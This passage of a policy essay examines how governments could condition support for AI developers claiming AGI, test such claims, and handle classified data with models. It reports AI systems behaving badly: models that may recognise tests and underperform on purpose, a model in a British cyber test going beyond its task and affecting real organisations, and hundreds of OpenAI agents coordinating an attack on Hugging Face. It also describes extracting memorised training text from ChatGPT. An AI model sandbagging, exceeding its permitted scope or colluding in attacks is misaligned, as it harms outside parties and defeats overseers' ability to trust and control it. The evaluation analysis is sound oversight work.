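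The method of enforcement depends on who has to trust the result. Within one country, evaluators working inside the company could examine its records of which models ran which jobs. Amodei wants such evaluators to have "employee-like access", and wants government agencies or testers they license to carry out compulsory tests. An agreement between the United States and China would need technology that lets each side check how the other uses its chips without revealing secrets. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, describes several methods, including chips that report on the code they run and power meters that reveal what kind of work a data centre is doing. None of these methods is mature, and by some estimates barely 50 people in the world are working on them.

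### An illustrative staged grant

This example, with illustrative terms and figures, shows how a government could combine these duties with support. The developer wants warnings about foreign spies, quicker permits for a data centre, a guarantee for half of a $4 billion loan, and work on classified models. The government divides its help into three stages.

| Stage | What the developer must show | What it receives | What ends the deal |
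|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Months 1–6 | It reports its strongest models, including those it uses only internally, and serious incidents within 72 hours; it gives an auditor chosen by the government full access | Classified threat warnings for cleared staff; faster handling of its facility clearance | A false report or a concealed incident |
| 2. Months 7–18 | The auditor confirms that its security meets the agreed standard; government hackers fail to steal the weights; each new model waits 60 days before doing AI research | Faster federal permits; loan guarantees in four parts of $500 million | A broken waiting period, or a security failure that it does not repair within 90 days |
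| 3. From month 19 | It keeps capability research within a fixed number of chips; outside testers find that its safeguards have kept up with its models | Contracts to build models from classified data on government premises | Research beyond the limit, or a refusal to pause a model that fails its safety tests |

The 72-hour deadline matches one in the FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026. Threat warnings come early because a theft would harm the country even if the rest of the deal failed. No stage depends on whether the system is AGI, so officials can start without settling that question.

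Suppose the government has guaranteed $1 billion when its evaluators discover that a new model was running research experiments on the 20th day of its waiting period. The government withholds the remaining $1 billion in guarantees and cancels the third stage. But it must still honour the guarantees it has given, since lenders would not accept guarantees that lapsed whenever a borrower misbehaved. It can't take back the threat warnings either. Its only bargaining power is what it has not yet handed over, which is a reason to keep each instalment small and leave the most valuable benefits until last.

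People who want to slow AI down would still object to the second stage, because a new data centre supplies more computing power for research. To meet that objection, the limit on chips would have to start before the data centre opened.

### Developers abroad, rivals and empty formalities

Critics of conditions warn that developers might move to a country with fewer rules. Buchanan and Collins worry that a shortage of electricity will push American companies to build data centres in the Gulf, where a host government could cut them off. If they are right that companies would go there for electricity, a deal that supplies power in exchange for duties gives a developer a reason to stay. A company that dislikes the terms can also decline the help. The objection is stronger against a compulsory pacing rule, which companies could not decline. Even then, a developer that left would find it hard to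 keep its American government customers and its power supply.

A stronger objection is that conditions would favour the developer's rivals. A careful American company that accepted the conditions might fall behind a careless one that refused the grant, so the Institute for Progress wants policies that do not systematically disadvantage cautious companies. The best answer is to apply the most important safety duties to every developer above a threshold and reserve the grant for additional work, though this would require legislation to bind companies that wanted no help.

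China is a harder problem because American rules do not bind it. Fist and colleagues concede that regulating only American companies could put those companies at a disadvantage. If American progress stopped completely during each wait and Chinese progress did not slow, three 90-day waits would use up a nine-month lead. The actual loss would probably be smaller, because American companies could keep working with their older models, and Chinese developers that copy American models would have fewer new ones to copy. Amodei also argues that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Mowshowitz (2026) endorses this reply in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. It is convincing for a six-week delay, but supporters of much longer delays would need either tighter chip controls or an agreement that China also kept.

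Conditions can also become a formality. A developer might hire a friendly auditor or produce a safety plan that nobody reads. Officials who had publicly backed the company would be reluctant to admit that it had failed. It would help if the government chose the auditor, published the tests in advance and ended payments automatically after a failure. Keeping a second supplier would also help, because a government that cannot do without the developer will probably forgive its failures.

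A government might also enforce its conditions to punish a company for unrelated disagreements. Winter and Bullock left wider emergency powers out of their proposals partly because of the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, in which they think the government appeared to abuse powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. For the same reason, the contract for a staged grant should list every ground for ending the deal, and the developer should be able to challenge a decision before a court or an independent panel.

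## Whether a government can check the claim

Officials can begin a staged grant before deciding whether the developer's system is AGI, but they will eventually have to decide. People who want to back the developer or slow it down both treat a credible claim as grounds for unusual measures, so someone has to find out how credible the claim is. A competent team with the developer's full cooperation could learn a great deal within months, but no official American test currently measures whether a model can do most intellectual work.

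### Turning AGI into something testable

Officials should define AGI in writing before anyone runs a test, so that the company cannot fit the definition to its scores. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, complains that AI companies do not make structured, standardised claims about risk that outsiders could cleanly verify or falsify. The claim "We have reached AGI" has the same defect, and a testable version might be that the system does at least as well as a qualified professional, given the same time and tools, on more than half of a random sample of non-physical work tasks.

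Microsoft and OpenAI struggled with this problem for years, because under their agreement Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). A 2023 agreement reportedly counted AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could earn the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to check than intelligence, but a popular product with narrow abilities might earn that much, and a general system might lose money.

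In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft changed their agreement so that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Their announcement did not name the panel's members or the tests it would use. On 27 April 2026 the companies made the payments between them independent of OpenAI's technical progress. Willison reads this as the end of the AGI clause, so the panel never had to rule.

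Under the plan, Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights if the panel agreed with OpenAI, so it had a strong reason to challenge weak evidence. Nobody has that incentive when a developer asks for public money and officials are eager to announce a national success. A government should copy this feature of the plan, for example by giving a separate team the sole task of arguing that the claim is false.

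### A signed statement and full access

The developer's chief executive would next sign a statement of facts. A useful statement would identify the exact version of the model, report every test result, including failures, and give the number of attempts at each task. It would also disclose any help the model received from people and any test material in its training data. A statement of personal belief, which is all Brockman offered, is less useful because it is hard to prove that someone does not hold an opinion.

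A company that knowingly makes a false statement of this kind could be prosecuted, because it is a federal crime to lie to an agency about something that matters to its decision. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly uses false information to obtain federal money can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties, and "knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth. Employees who expose the fraud can sue on the government's behalf and keep part of what it recovers. If the company sells shares, investors who relied on the same statement may also be able to sue. If the company's lawyers insist on weakening the claim before anyone signs it, officials will have some reason to doubt the original claim even before the first test.

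The testers then need access to the model, its weights and its training records. Access through the company's ordinary interface is easiest to arrange, but the company could route hard questions to another model or to its staff. With the weights, testers can run the system on computers they control and retrain it to see how its behaviour changes. The training records let them check whether the model was trained on the test. Testers who use classified tasks also need clearances.

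To keep the weights from spies, the testers might work on guarded machines at the developer's premises rather than take a copy. Either way, they should record a cryptographic fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A second team can use this code to confirm that it has the same model.

### Tests against human experts

A held-out test uses tasks that the developer has never seen and could not have trained on. The government might pay professionals in 60 occupations to supply five tasks each from unpublished work, then pay other professionals to attempt the same 300 tasks under the same conditions as the system. Graders would compare the results without knowing which ones came from a person. If the system did at least as well as the professionals on 60% of the tasks, the usual 95% margin of sampling error would put the true figure between about 54% and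 66%, which is more than half. With only 50 tasks, the range would be about 46% to 74%, so the true figure could be less than half.

Existing benchmarks are cheaper, but the best models already score near the maximum on many of them. Once a model gets nearly everything right, officials know that its ability exceeds the test but not by how much. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR's evaluators said they would need to write more hard tasks. They also saw the model misread nuanced instructions and, on an open-ended research task, choose poor measures of success to pursue. They judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. A model can therefore exceed the available tests and still lack skills that professional work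 requires.

A single spectacular feat is also poor evidence of generality, because the company decides which feats to announce. If a system has a 1% chance of solving each of 300 famous problems, it has about a 95% chance of solving at least one, and the company need not mention the failures. The success would be real and might be important, but a proof of an old conjecture gives officials little reason to think the same system can settle a tax dispute or plan a hospital's staffing. The testers should therefore choose the tasks and count every attempt.

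Testers also have to draw out the system's full ability. A model may score badly because it lacks the right software, runs out of time or has safeguards that make it refuse. To avoid this, the developer's engineers could set up the system on practice tasks and then leave before the real test begins. A model that recognises a test and changes its behaviour, or does badly on purpose, is harder to deal with. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations the possibility that models have stronger hidden abilities, and are aware of tests more often, than the company believes. If testers briefly retrain the model on similar tasks and its score jumps, it may have been holding back.

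A developer that wants special status will gladly help its model score well on office work, but it has less reason to help testers find a dangerous ability that might delay a release. Testers should therefore not rely on the developer's engineers when looking for dangerous abilities.

Testing a model's full abilities can also harm people outside the test. The AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests advanced models, asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had deliberately enabled internet access, and the model ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended test and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute no longer enables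 internet access by default in its cyber tests.

Cutting the connection also prevents anyone outside from feeding answers to the system. Testers would also search the training records for the tasks and for close copies of them. They could change the names, numbers and facts in each task and run it again. If the score falls sharply, the model had probably memorised answers.

Finally, a second team would repeat the exercise at another site, with its own tasks, human experts and graders.

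### How much a pass should change officials' minds

The figures in this example are invented. Before any test, officials think there is a 20% chance that the claim is true. A system that is AGI passes the test 90% of the time, while one that is not passes 15% of the time, through luck, leaked answers or unusual strength in the areas tested. The table shows the expected results for 100 such claims.

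| Stage | True claims remaining | False claims remaining | Chance that a remaining claim is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before testing | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| After passing one test | 18 | 12 | 60% |
| After passing a second, independent test | 16.2 | 1.8 | 90% |
| After passing the first test's tasks again instead | 17.6 | 10.8 | 62% |

After one pass, there is still a 40% chance that the claim is false. The test is usually right, but false claims outnumbered true ones by four to one at the start, so many false claims pass even with a modest error rate. If the system had failed the first test, the chance that the claim was true would have dropped to about 3%.

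The second test is so valuable because a false system that was lucky once is unlikely to be lucky again on different tasks. This advantage disappears if the tasks are reused, because a model that passed because its training data contained the answers will pass again. The last row uses assumed repeat rates of 98% for true systems and 90% for false ones, so the second pass does little to separate them. Officials therefore learn little more from a developer's five passes on one benchmark than from a single pass.

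Officials would gain more by preventing false passes than by helping true systems do better. If perfect preparation raised the pass rate of true systems from 90% to 100%, a single pass would raise officials' confidence in the claim from 60% to 62.5%. If better checks for leaks and for human help instead cut the false pass rate from 15% to 5%, a single pass would raise it to about 82%.

Officials can estimate the rate of false passes by giving the test to older models that everyone agrees are not AGI. The 90% figure is harder to estimate because there is no undisputed AGI to test, though it would help to know how often human professionals pass. The starting figure is a matter of judgement. A sceptic who began at 5% would be only about 65% confident after the system passed both tests.

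### What governments can test today

In the United States, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, is the natural place for the first test. In 2025 it compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, so its experience goes beyond cyber skills. But *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) describes CAISI as a tiny division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research.

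The centre's independence is also in doubt. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, and is supposed to be an independent division of the department. But according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its staff have been reporting informally to a White House office. If the president had already praised a developer's breakthrough, those employees might find it hard to tell his aides that the system had failed.

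Commerce also has the beginnings of a held-out test. In July, its National Institute of Standards and Technology introduced an evaluation platform that grades models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The platform covers only selected areas, so the institute would have to add many more before a high grade could support a claim about most intellectual work. Britain's AI Security Institute could provide a second site, since it has already tested a leading American model without its usual safeguards. The two governments would have to agree on how to protect the model weights, and the British team would have to write its own tasks.

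The closest thing to an official procedure for checking such a claim is the NSA's designation of covered frontier models under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. The White House gave the Treasury, the NSA and the civilian cyber agency CISA 60 days to create a classified benchmark and set its threshold. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the deadline at 1 August.

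This process could not settle the developer's claim, because the benchmark measures cyber ability rather than generality, and a developer can choose not to take part. The voluntary access also lasts only 30 days. An unsigned draft had allowed 90, according to IAPP's *unpacking the white house executive order on frontier ai cybersecurity*. Even 90 days would be short for a test that included projects lasting months, and 30 would leave little time for a second team.

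The government has good reason to hide the benchmark's tasks, since developers could otherwise train on them, but it could still publish its criteria. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) contrasts the classified American process with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying risk are public, so developers there can read the rule they have to meet.

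Mingyan Liu raises a related objection in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), which is that the NSA's director helps set the standard and also decides which models meet it, so no outside expert could catch a mistake. Liu proposes that the Pentagon appoint assessors from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure buildings and technical staff. These centres do not depend on money from the developers they would assess, and federal agencies would still make the final decision. They would also be suitable as the second site in a test of AGI if they wrote their own tasks.

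### The lawsuit over the secret framework

The order also called for a voluntary framework, which the White House finished in August and kept private, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). On 3 August, an unnamed official would not describe its contents, though it was not classified. The non-profit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act four days later, and on 1 September it sued four federal agencies in Washington.

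Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) asks for the framework's text, the names of the participants, the legal authority for the programme and the criteria for choosing trusted partners. It argues that Congress cannot oversee rules it has not seen, and that excluded companies cannot learn why they were left out. Independent evaluators also do not know whether the government tests for failures they have found, such as the breakout in which OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face.

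The group has deliberately not asked for the classified benchmark or the threshold a model must cross. If it wins, the public will learn who takes part and on what terms, but still won't be able to judge whether the tests are good. Judging the tests would require an outside assessor with a security clearance, as Liu proposes.

The Hugging Face case shows how much outsiders can learn from a company's records. OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another organisation that studies AI risk, to examine about 1,300 transcripts. The two organisations worked out how roughly 1,200 AI agents had coordinated on a message board and how some 700 of them had joined the attack. According to the complaint, they published their analysis within about six weeks of the incident.

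### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has also checked a developer's general claims about its own systems. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the first step, a pilot study of the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Three METR researchers later reviewed the argument in Anthropic's August risk report that misalignment in its models posed little danger of catastrophe.

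Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes disclosed the limits of their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal report and considered their work "relatively lightweight". They started before Anthropic announced new arrangements for independent evaluators, and did not have the access described in the announcement. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and its feedback did not change their conclusions.

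A government could ask reviewers of an AGI claim to disclose what they saw and who could edit the result. It should not give the company a veto.

METR went much further in two reports on 5 November. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR's researchers interviewed employees and analysed internal data that Anthropic provided over about 11 weeks. They estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that AI's contribution to the research explained much of the speed-up. They warned that progress on messier tasks, which are harder to grade, might have been slower.

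Using this access, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report had understated the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. A government that relied on the public report could have missed this.

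However, readers cannot check much of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR's researchers found most informative, because it might help other developers. METR had kept the right to reveal that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Officials with legal access to the full evidence could check the reasoning without publishing the company's secrets.

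*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026), written before these reviews, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that the company cannot withdraw. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. It takes no payment for its assessments, but the companies give it free use of their models.

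METR's November findings contradicted Anthropic's public report in the same month that the company planned to sell shares, which is some evidence against the charge that METR is too close to Anthropic. The objection that METR lacks authority is harder to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and could have chosen not to. A government could write reviewers' access into its agreement with the developer, pay the reviewers itself and hold them to the conflict-of-interest rules that bind financial auditors.

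### Cold fusion in 1989

Congress has faced a similar request before. On 23 March 1989 the chemists Stanley Pons and Martin Fleischmann announced at the University of Utah that they had produced nuclear fusion in a small glass cell at room temperature. Less than five weeks later the university's president, Chase Peterson, asked a House committee for $25 million towards a research centre. Ira Magaziner, a consultant who testified with him, warned that Japan might otherwise take the lead in commercialising the discovery.

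Physicists objected from the start that fusion at the power the chemists claimed should have released enough neutrons to kill anyone standing nearby. The chemists had reported roughly a billion times fewer. Researchers at Georgia Tech repeated the experiment and announced in April that they had detected neutrons, but withdrew the result within days because heat had affected their detector. On 1 May, 39 days after the Utah announcement, a group from Caltech told a physics conference in Baltimore that it could not reproduce the extra heat, and it pointed to likely errors in the original measurements.

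The energy secretary, James Watkins, had meanwhile asked an advisory board to investigate. Its panel visited several laboratories, including the one in Utah, and published an interim report in July and a final report in November. The panel found no convincing evidence of a useful new source of energy and advised against special funding or a dedicated research centre. It was open to modest funding for focused experiments through ordinary grants.

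Within six weeks, the main checks, known physics and independent replication, had produced serious evidence against the claim. The government gave its full answer in less than eight months. Congress never provided the $25 million. The state of Utah had set aside $5 million about two weeks after the announcement, and the institute funded with that money closed in 1991.

### Dennis Montgomery's software

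Secrecy made the second error much harder to correct. In 2003 Dennis Montgomery, a software developer in Nevada, persuaded American intelligence officials that his program could find hidden terrorist messages in Al Jazeera broadcasts. That December the Bush administration raised the national threat level, and several transatlantic flights were cancelled or turned back, partly because officials thought the program had found flight numbers. Eric Lichtblau and James Risen described the affair in the New York Times in 2011.

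French officials, whose country's flights were among those affected, commissioned their own technical study. It concluded that the broadcasts did not contain the messages, and the CIA stopped relying on the program within months. The French investigators could check the claim without understanding how the software worked, because anyone could record the broadcasts and examine whether they could contain the supposed codes.

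The CIA did not make the failure public, and other parts of the government kept buying Montgomery's technology. The Air Force agreed to a $3 million contract for it in 2009, more than five years after the false alarm. By then, former colleagues had told the FBI that he had rigged demonstrations of other software for military visitors by having a person secretly supply what the program appeared to recognise. Testers would probably have noticed this if they had run the software on their own disconnected computers.

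Montgomery denied that his software was a hoax and sued Risen for libel. A federal judge ruled against him in 2016, largely because he had not produced the software, so nobody could test whether it worked. An agency could have demanded the software for testing before it signed a contract. It could also have told every other agency when the program failed, without revealing anything about the intelligence involved.

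The physicists and the French investigators each worked out what else would have to be true if the claim were true, then checked whether it was. Officials can do this with an AI developer while the slower tests are under way. A company whose system does most intellectual work should be using it for its own accounts, contracts and research, and its records should show far less human labour behind each result. METR's study of the pace of research at Anthropic was a check of this kind. If a developer still needs as many accountants and engineers as before, the reason might be law, habit or a shortage of chips, but officials should hear that explanation before they accept the claim.

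## Whether classified data can be shared safely, and who can order secrecy

A developer that passed every test would still have no right to see government secrets. Access depends on a contract, background checks and an official's judgement that the company needs the information. Officials may also want a company to keep its own discoveries secret. In 2026 the NSA reportedly asked leading AI companies to pause their research on breaking encryption, and it is unclear what law, if any, would have let the agency require them to.

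### How a company gets access

An American company can get a facility clearance only if a federal agency, or a contractor that already holds a clearance, sponsors it for a particular contract that requires classified information. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, handles most cases. It clears the company's top executives and its security officer, and it asks who owns, finances and influences the business.

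Officials call this last question foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). The company must declare, for example, any foreign investor with 5% or more of its shares, any foreign directors and any debts to foreign lenders. These ties do not automatically disqualify it. If a foreign investor has a minority stake and a representative on the board, the company might agree to keep that representative away from classified work. If foreigners control the company, they may have to transfer their voting rights to American citizens whom the government approves. Leading AI developers raise money around the world (Qatar's sovereign wealth fund invested in Anthropic in 2025), so they can expect a more complicated review than a small domestic supplier would face.

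Even if a company has a facility clearance, each employee who sees classified data needs a personal clearance, which normally requires American citizenship, and a "need to know" the particular information for an assigned task. The company also needs approved rooms and computers. A developer can avoid part of this work through a partner. Anthropic's Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks under a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and servers, as Erik German (2026) explains in *These startups are racing to make AI safe*.

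The Atomic Energy Act, first passed in 1946 and rewritten in 1954, created a separate category for nuclear secrets called Restricted Data. It covers information about the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the special materials that fuel them, and the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. The Energy Department controls this category and issues its own clearances, but it can accept the Pentagon's clearances for some defence contractors.

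| Step | Main source of the rule | What an official could speed up |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship | Executive order and regulation | An agency could sponsor the company immediately and start with a small contract |
| Foreign-ownership review | Mostly regulation; a statute restricts the most sensitive contracts with companies that foreign governments control | Reviewers could start early and accept temporary protections |
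| Staff clearances | Executive orders, with some disqualifications in statute | Investigators could put these applicants first and grant interim clearances |
| Rooms and computers | Regulation and agency standards | An agency could lend space in a building it already uses for secret work |
| Nuclear data | Atomic Energy Act | The Energy Department could hurry an investigation, but needs a formal finding to give access before it ends |

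A president could rewrite much of this system, because the industrial security programme rests on a 1993 executive order. But the checks exist to find employees and investors who might pass secrets to another country, and waiving the checks would not reduce that risk. Officials can safely save more time by removing the queues for checks than by skipping them.

The developer may not need a facility clearance for everything it wants. The Department of Homeland Security can sponsor clearances for individuals at companies that run critical infrastructure, and those individuals can then read a threat report in a government office. An intelligence agency can also remove the details that would expose its sources and release the rest. For example, a company can use a warning to change a password system that foreign hackers have broken without knowing how the agency found out.

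### Four ways to use secrets with a model

The government can use classified information with a model in four main ways, and each exposes the information to different people.

| Arrangement | Main benefit | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Officials test the model on secret tasks | They learn whether it can help with, say, a weapon design | The company may not learn enough to fix a failure |
| The model looks up secret documents without training on them | Answers use current information that the person asking may see | A wrong permission or a stored copy exposes a document |
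| A copy trains on secrets inside a government facility | It can learn specialist language and patterns across many documents | Users may extract secrets that they are not cleared to know |
| The company receives the data | Its best engineers and largest computers can work on it | Foreign spies have another reason to attack the company, and secrets could enter its commercial models |

Testing requires telling the company the least. Officials can run the model on their own computers, keep the questions and answers to themselves, and tell the company only which subjects caused problems. They can sometimes also help the company fix those problems without revealing secrets. In August 2025 Anthropic announced a filter that detects worrying conversations about nuclear weapons. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American arsenal, gave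 Anthropic's engineers a list of warning signs that it was able to share. Anthropic built the filter from that list, and in early tests the filter correctly sorted about 96% of artificial conversations.

For everyday work, agencies can let a model look up information in their documents, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. Software first converts the documents into strings of numbers that represent their meaning and stores them in a secure library. When an analyst asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf, the software finds the most relevant passages among the documents that analyst is allowed to see. It gives them to the model with the question, and the model writes an answer. The system can then delete the exchange. The model's weights never change, so if the agency removes a document from the library, the next answer cannot draw on it.

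German gives the example of an analyst who works on Iraq and should not read about American informants in China. The analyst's library contains no files on China, so the model cannot reveal them whatever the analyst asks. But the model reads only the passages that the search finds, so it could easily miss a pattern spread thinly over 100,000 reports. Finding such patterns is one of the main reasons to train a model on the reports. "Feed it enough, it knows too much," Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst, told German, describing the choice as a Catch-22.

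Sending the data to the company is the hardest arrangement to justify. The government could require separate computers and cleared staff, but that would be much like building a government facility on the company's premises. Without those precautions, the data would be only as secure as the company's ordinary network, and the government would have little control over which future models were trained on it.

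### Why a model trained on secrets may itself be secret

A model's weights can store passages of its training text, and people can extract them. In 2021 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered more than 600 such passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained people's names and contact details, and some had appeared in only one document. Two years later Carlini and another group extracted more than 10,000 passages from ChatGPT with about $200 worth of questions. Their simplest method was to ask it to repeat one word forever. It eventually stopped repeating the word and produced other text, some of it copied from its training data. Training ChatGPT to behave like an assistant had mostly hidden the memorised text without removing it.

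These experiments counted only exact copies, so they probably understate the danger for an intelligence agency. A model that paraphrased a report but named the informant would do as much damage as one that quoted it. But a model on a disconnected government network would be less exposed than ChatGPT, because only cleared people could question it.

Those cleared people do not all have access to the same information. Agencies divide their most sensitive information into compartments and give people access only to those for which they have a need to know. If every analyst's AI assistant has learned from every compartment, "Compartmentalization goes out the window," Brian Raymond, another former CIA analyst, told German. Under the executive order that governs classification, anyone who restates classified information in a new form must carry over its original markings. The order dates from 2009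 and was not written with language models in mind. A cautious way to apply it is to treat the trained weights as if they contained everything in the training data, and to let only people authorized to read all of that data use the model.

That could leave an agency with a powerful model that hardly anyone is allowed to use. If an agency had 20 compartments, it would need more than a million models to have a separate one for every possible combination of permissions. In 2024, William Fleshman and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University proposed training one small add-on for each compartment instead and leaving the main model unchanged. When an analyst logged in, the system would load only the add-ons that matched the analyst's permissions. The agency would need 20 add-ons rather than a million models, although it would still have to check how well the add-ons worked together.

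Differential privacy, another method, adds random noise during training so that no single document has much effect on the model. A number written *ε* sets the strength of the protection. Adding or removing one document can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most *e*^*ε*, which is about 1.6 if *ε* is 0.5. But if ten reports mention the same secret, the limit for all ten is *e*^5, or about 148. The method therefore protects a detail from one report much better than a large secret programme described in hundreds. More noise strengthens the protection but makes the model less accurate.

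An agency can reduce leaks with these methods, but it can't yet prove that a secret has been removed from a trained model. Lookup is therefore the better default, and officials who want to train a copy should first show that lookup fails at an important task.

### What the Pentagon and the Energy Department have done

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon planned to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train versions of their models on classified data. Models on classified networks had previously processed such data but had not been trained on it. The training would take place in accredited data centres, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would need clearances to see any of it, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. The Pentagon intended to try the method on unclassified data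 first. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes the results as separate versions for military use, so they would not be the models the companies sell to everyone else.

This plan resembles what Lehane had requested for OpenAI a year earlier, which also included custom models and government premises. The developer would get a contract and some experience, but its commercial product would not improve unless its engineers applied what they had learned to their other work.

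Progress since then is hard to judge from outside. In April GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's own chatbot service, had more than a million users but handled only unclassified work. An official told German that the department wanted AI tools at "all classification levels" but would not give a timetable. In September Vincent (2026), in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, reported early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. A company can tune a model on public manuals and unclassified exercises, so the phrase does not show that training on classified data has begun.

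Lookup also makes it easier to switch models, as the move away from Anthropic shows. An agency that keeps its secrets in a separate library can connect another company's model to it. If the agency had trained those secrets into Claude, it would have had to train another model on them, then guard or destroy the old copy.

The Energy Department has gone furthest in bringing companies and laboratories together. President Trump launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. He told the department to build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers with scientific data from the government, universities and industry. The department is to use it to train scientific models and run AI agents that test hypotheses, and had 270 days to demonstrate it on at least one scientific problem. By the end of December 2025 the department had signed agreements with 24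 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

The Genesis Mission order requires the department to apply the existing classification rules and to vet outside partners before they use its data or models, so joining the mission does not give a company access to nuclear secrets. Much of the useful material, such as measurements of new alloys or simulations of fusion plasma, does not need to be secret. OpenAI has a more direct connection to weapons research. In January 2025 it agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for scientists at the three nuclear weapons laboratories. Because the model runs on the government's computer, the government does not have to send its data to OpenAI.

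### When the government can make a company's results secret

The executive order on classification lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, produced it, paid for it or otherwise controls it. That usually excludes a discovery that a company makes with its own money and staff, but it may include the same discovery made under a government contract. A developer that accepts classified work should therefore settle in advance which of its results the government will control.

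The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government keep some private inventions secret when their inventors apply for patents. The Patent Office shows sensitive applications to defence agencies. If an agency finds that publication would harm national security, the office withholds the patent and orders the inventor to keep the invention secret. Each order lasts up to a year, but officials can renew it indefinitely. More than 5,000 orders have been in force in recent years. Inventors under an order can claim compensation, but those who disobey can lose their patent rights and go to prison for up to two years.

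In 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, received a secrecy order after he applied for a patent on an encryption device. The government withdrew it within months, after public protests. AI companies can avoid such orders by not applying for patents. They can instead keep a new training method as a trade secret or publish a mathematical result as a paper.

Nuclear data has no such gap. Lawyers call Restricted Data "born secret" because it is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it. If an AI model worked out a new weapon design from public physics, the Energy Department would probably regard the design as Restricted Data even if no government employee had seen it. A company that published it could face prosecution, and the government could ask a court to stop publication in advance.

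A court order of that kind is a prior restraint, which American judges almost always reject under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, conclude that a scheme to classify AI research would count as one. To defend it, the government would have to show that publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. They think courts might give commercial research less protection than academic research. They also think a model's algorithms are probably protected speech but its weights are not, so officials could more easily restrict the release of a model than the publication of a paper. In their view, an agency would need new authority from Congress to restrict either.

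### The Progressive case

The government has won such an order over nuclear secrets once, but the secret became public anyway. In 1979 *The Progressive*, a small political magazine in Wisconsin, planned to publish Howard Morland's explanation of how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland, who had never held a security clearance, had pieced the design together from public writings, interviews and visits to weapons plants. The Energy Department said the article contained Restricted Data, and the Justice Department sued.

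Judge Robert Warren stopped publication in March. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country build a bomb sooner, though he did not think it would let a reader build one at home. He reasoned that he could later correct the mistake of wrongly silencing the magazine, but nobody could undo a nuclear war.

While the magazine appealed, researchers found that the government had mistakenly left weapon design reports on the open shelves of a library at Los Alamos. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected information about nuclear weapons, wrote a letter that described much of the same design, and a newspaper in Madison printed it on 16 September. The government dropped its case the next day, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No higher court ever decided whether the "born secret" rule is constitutional.

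Warren's order delayed disclosure by about six months because few people were trying to work out the secret and the government could take each of them to court. It could not have delayed a discovery that foreign researchers were likely to make for themselves.

### The request to pause cryptography research

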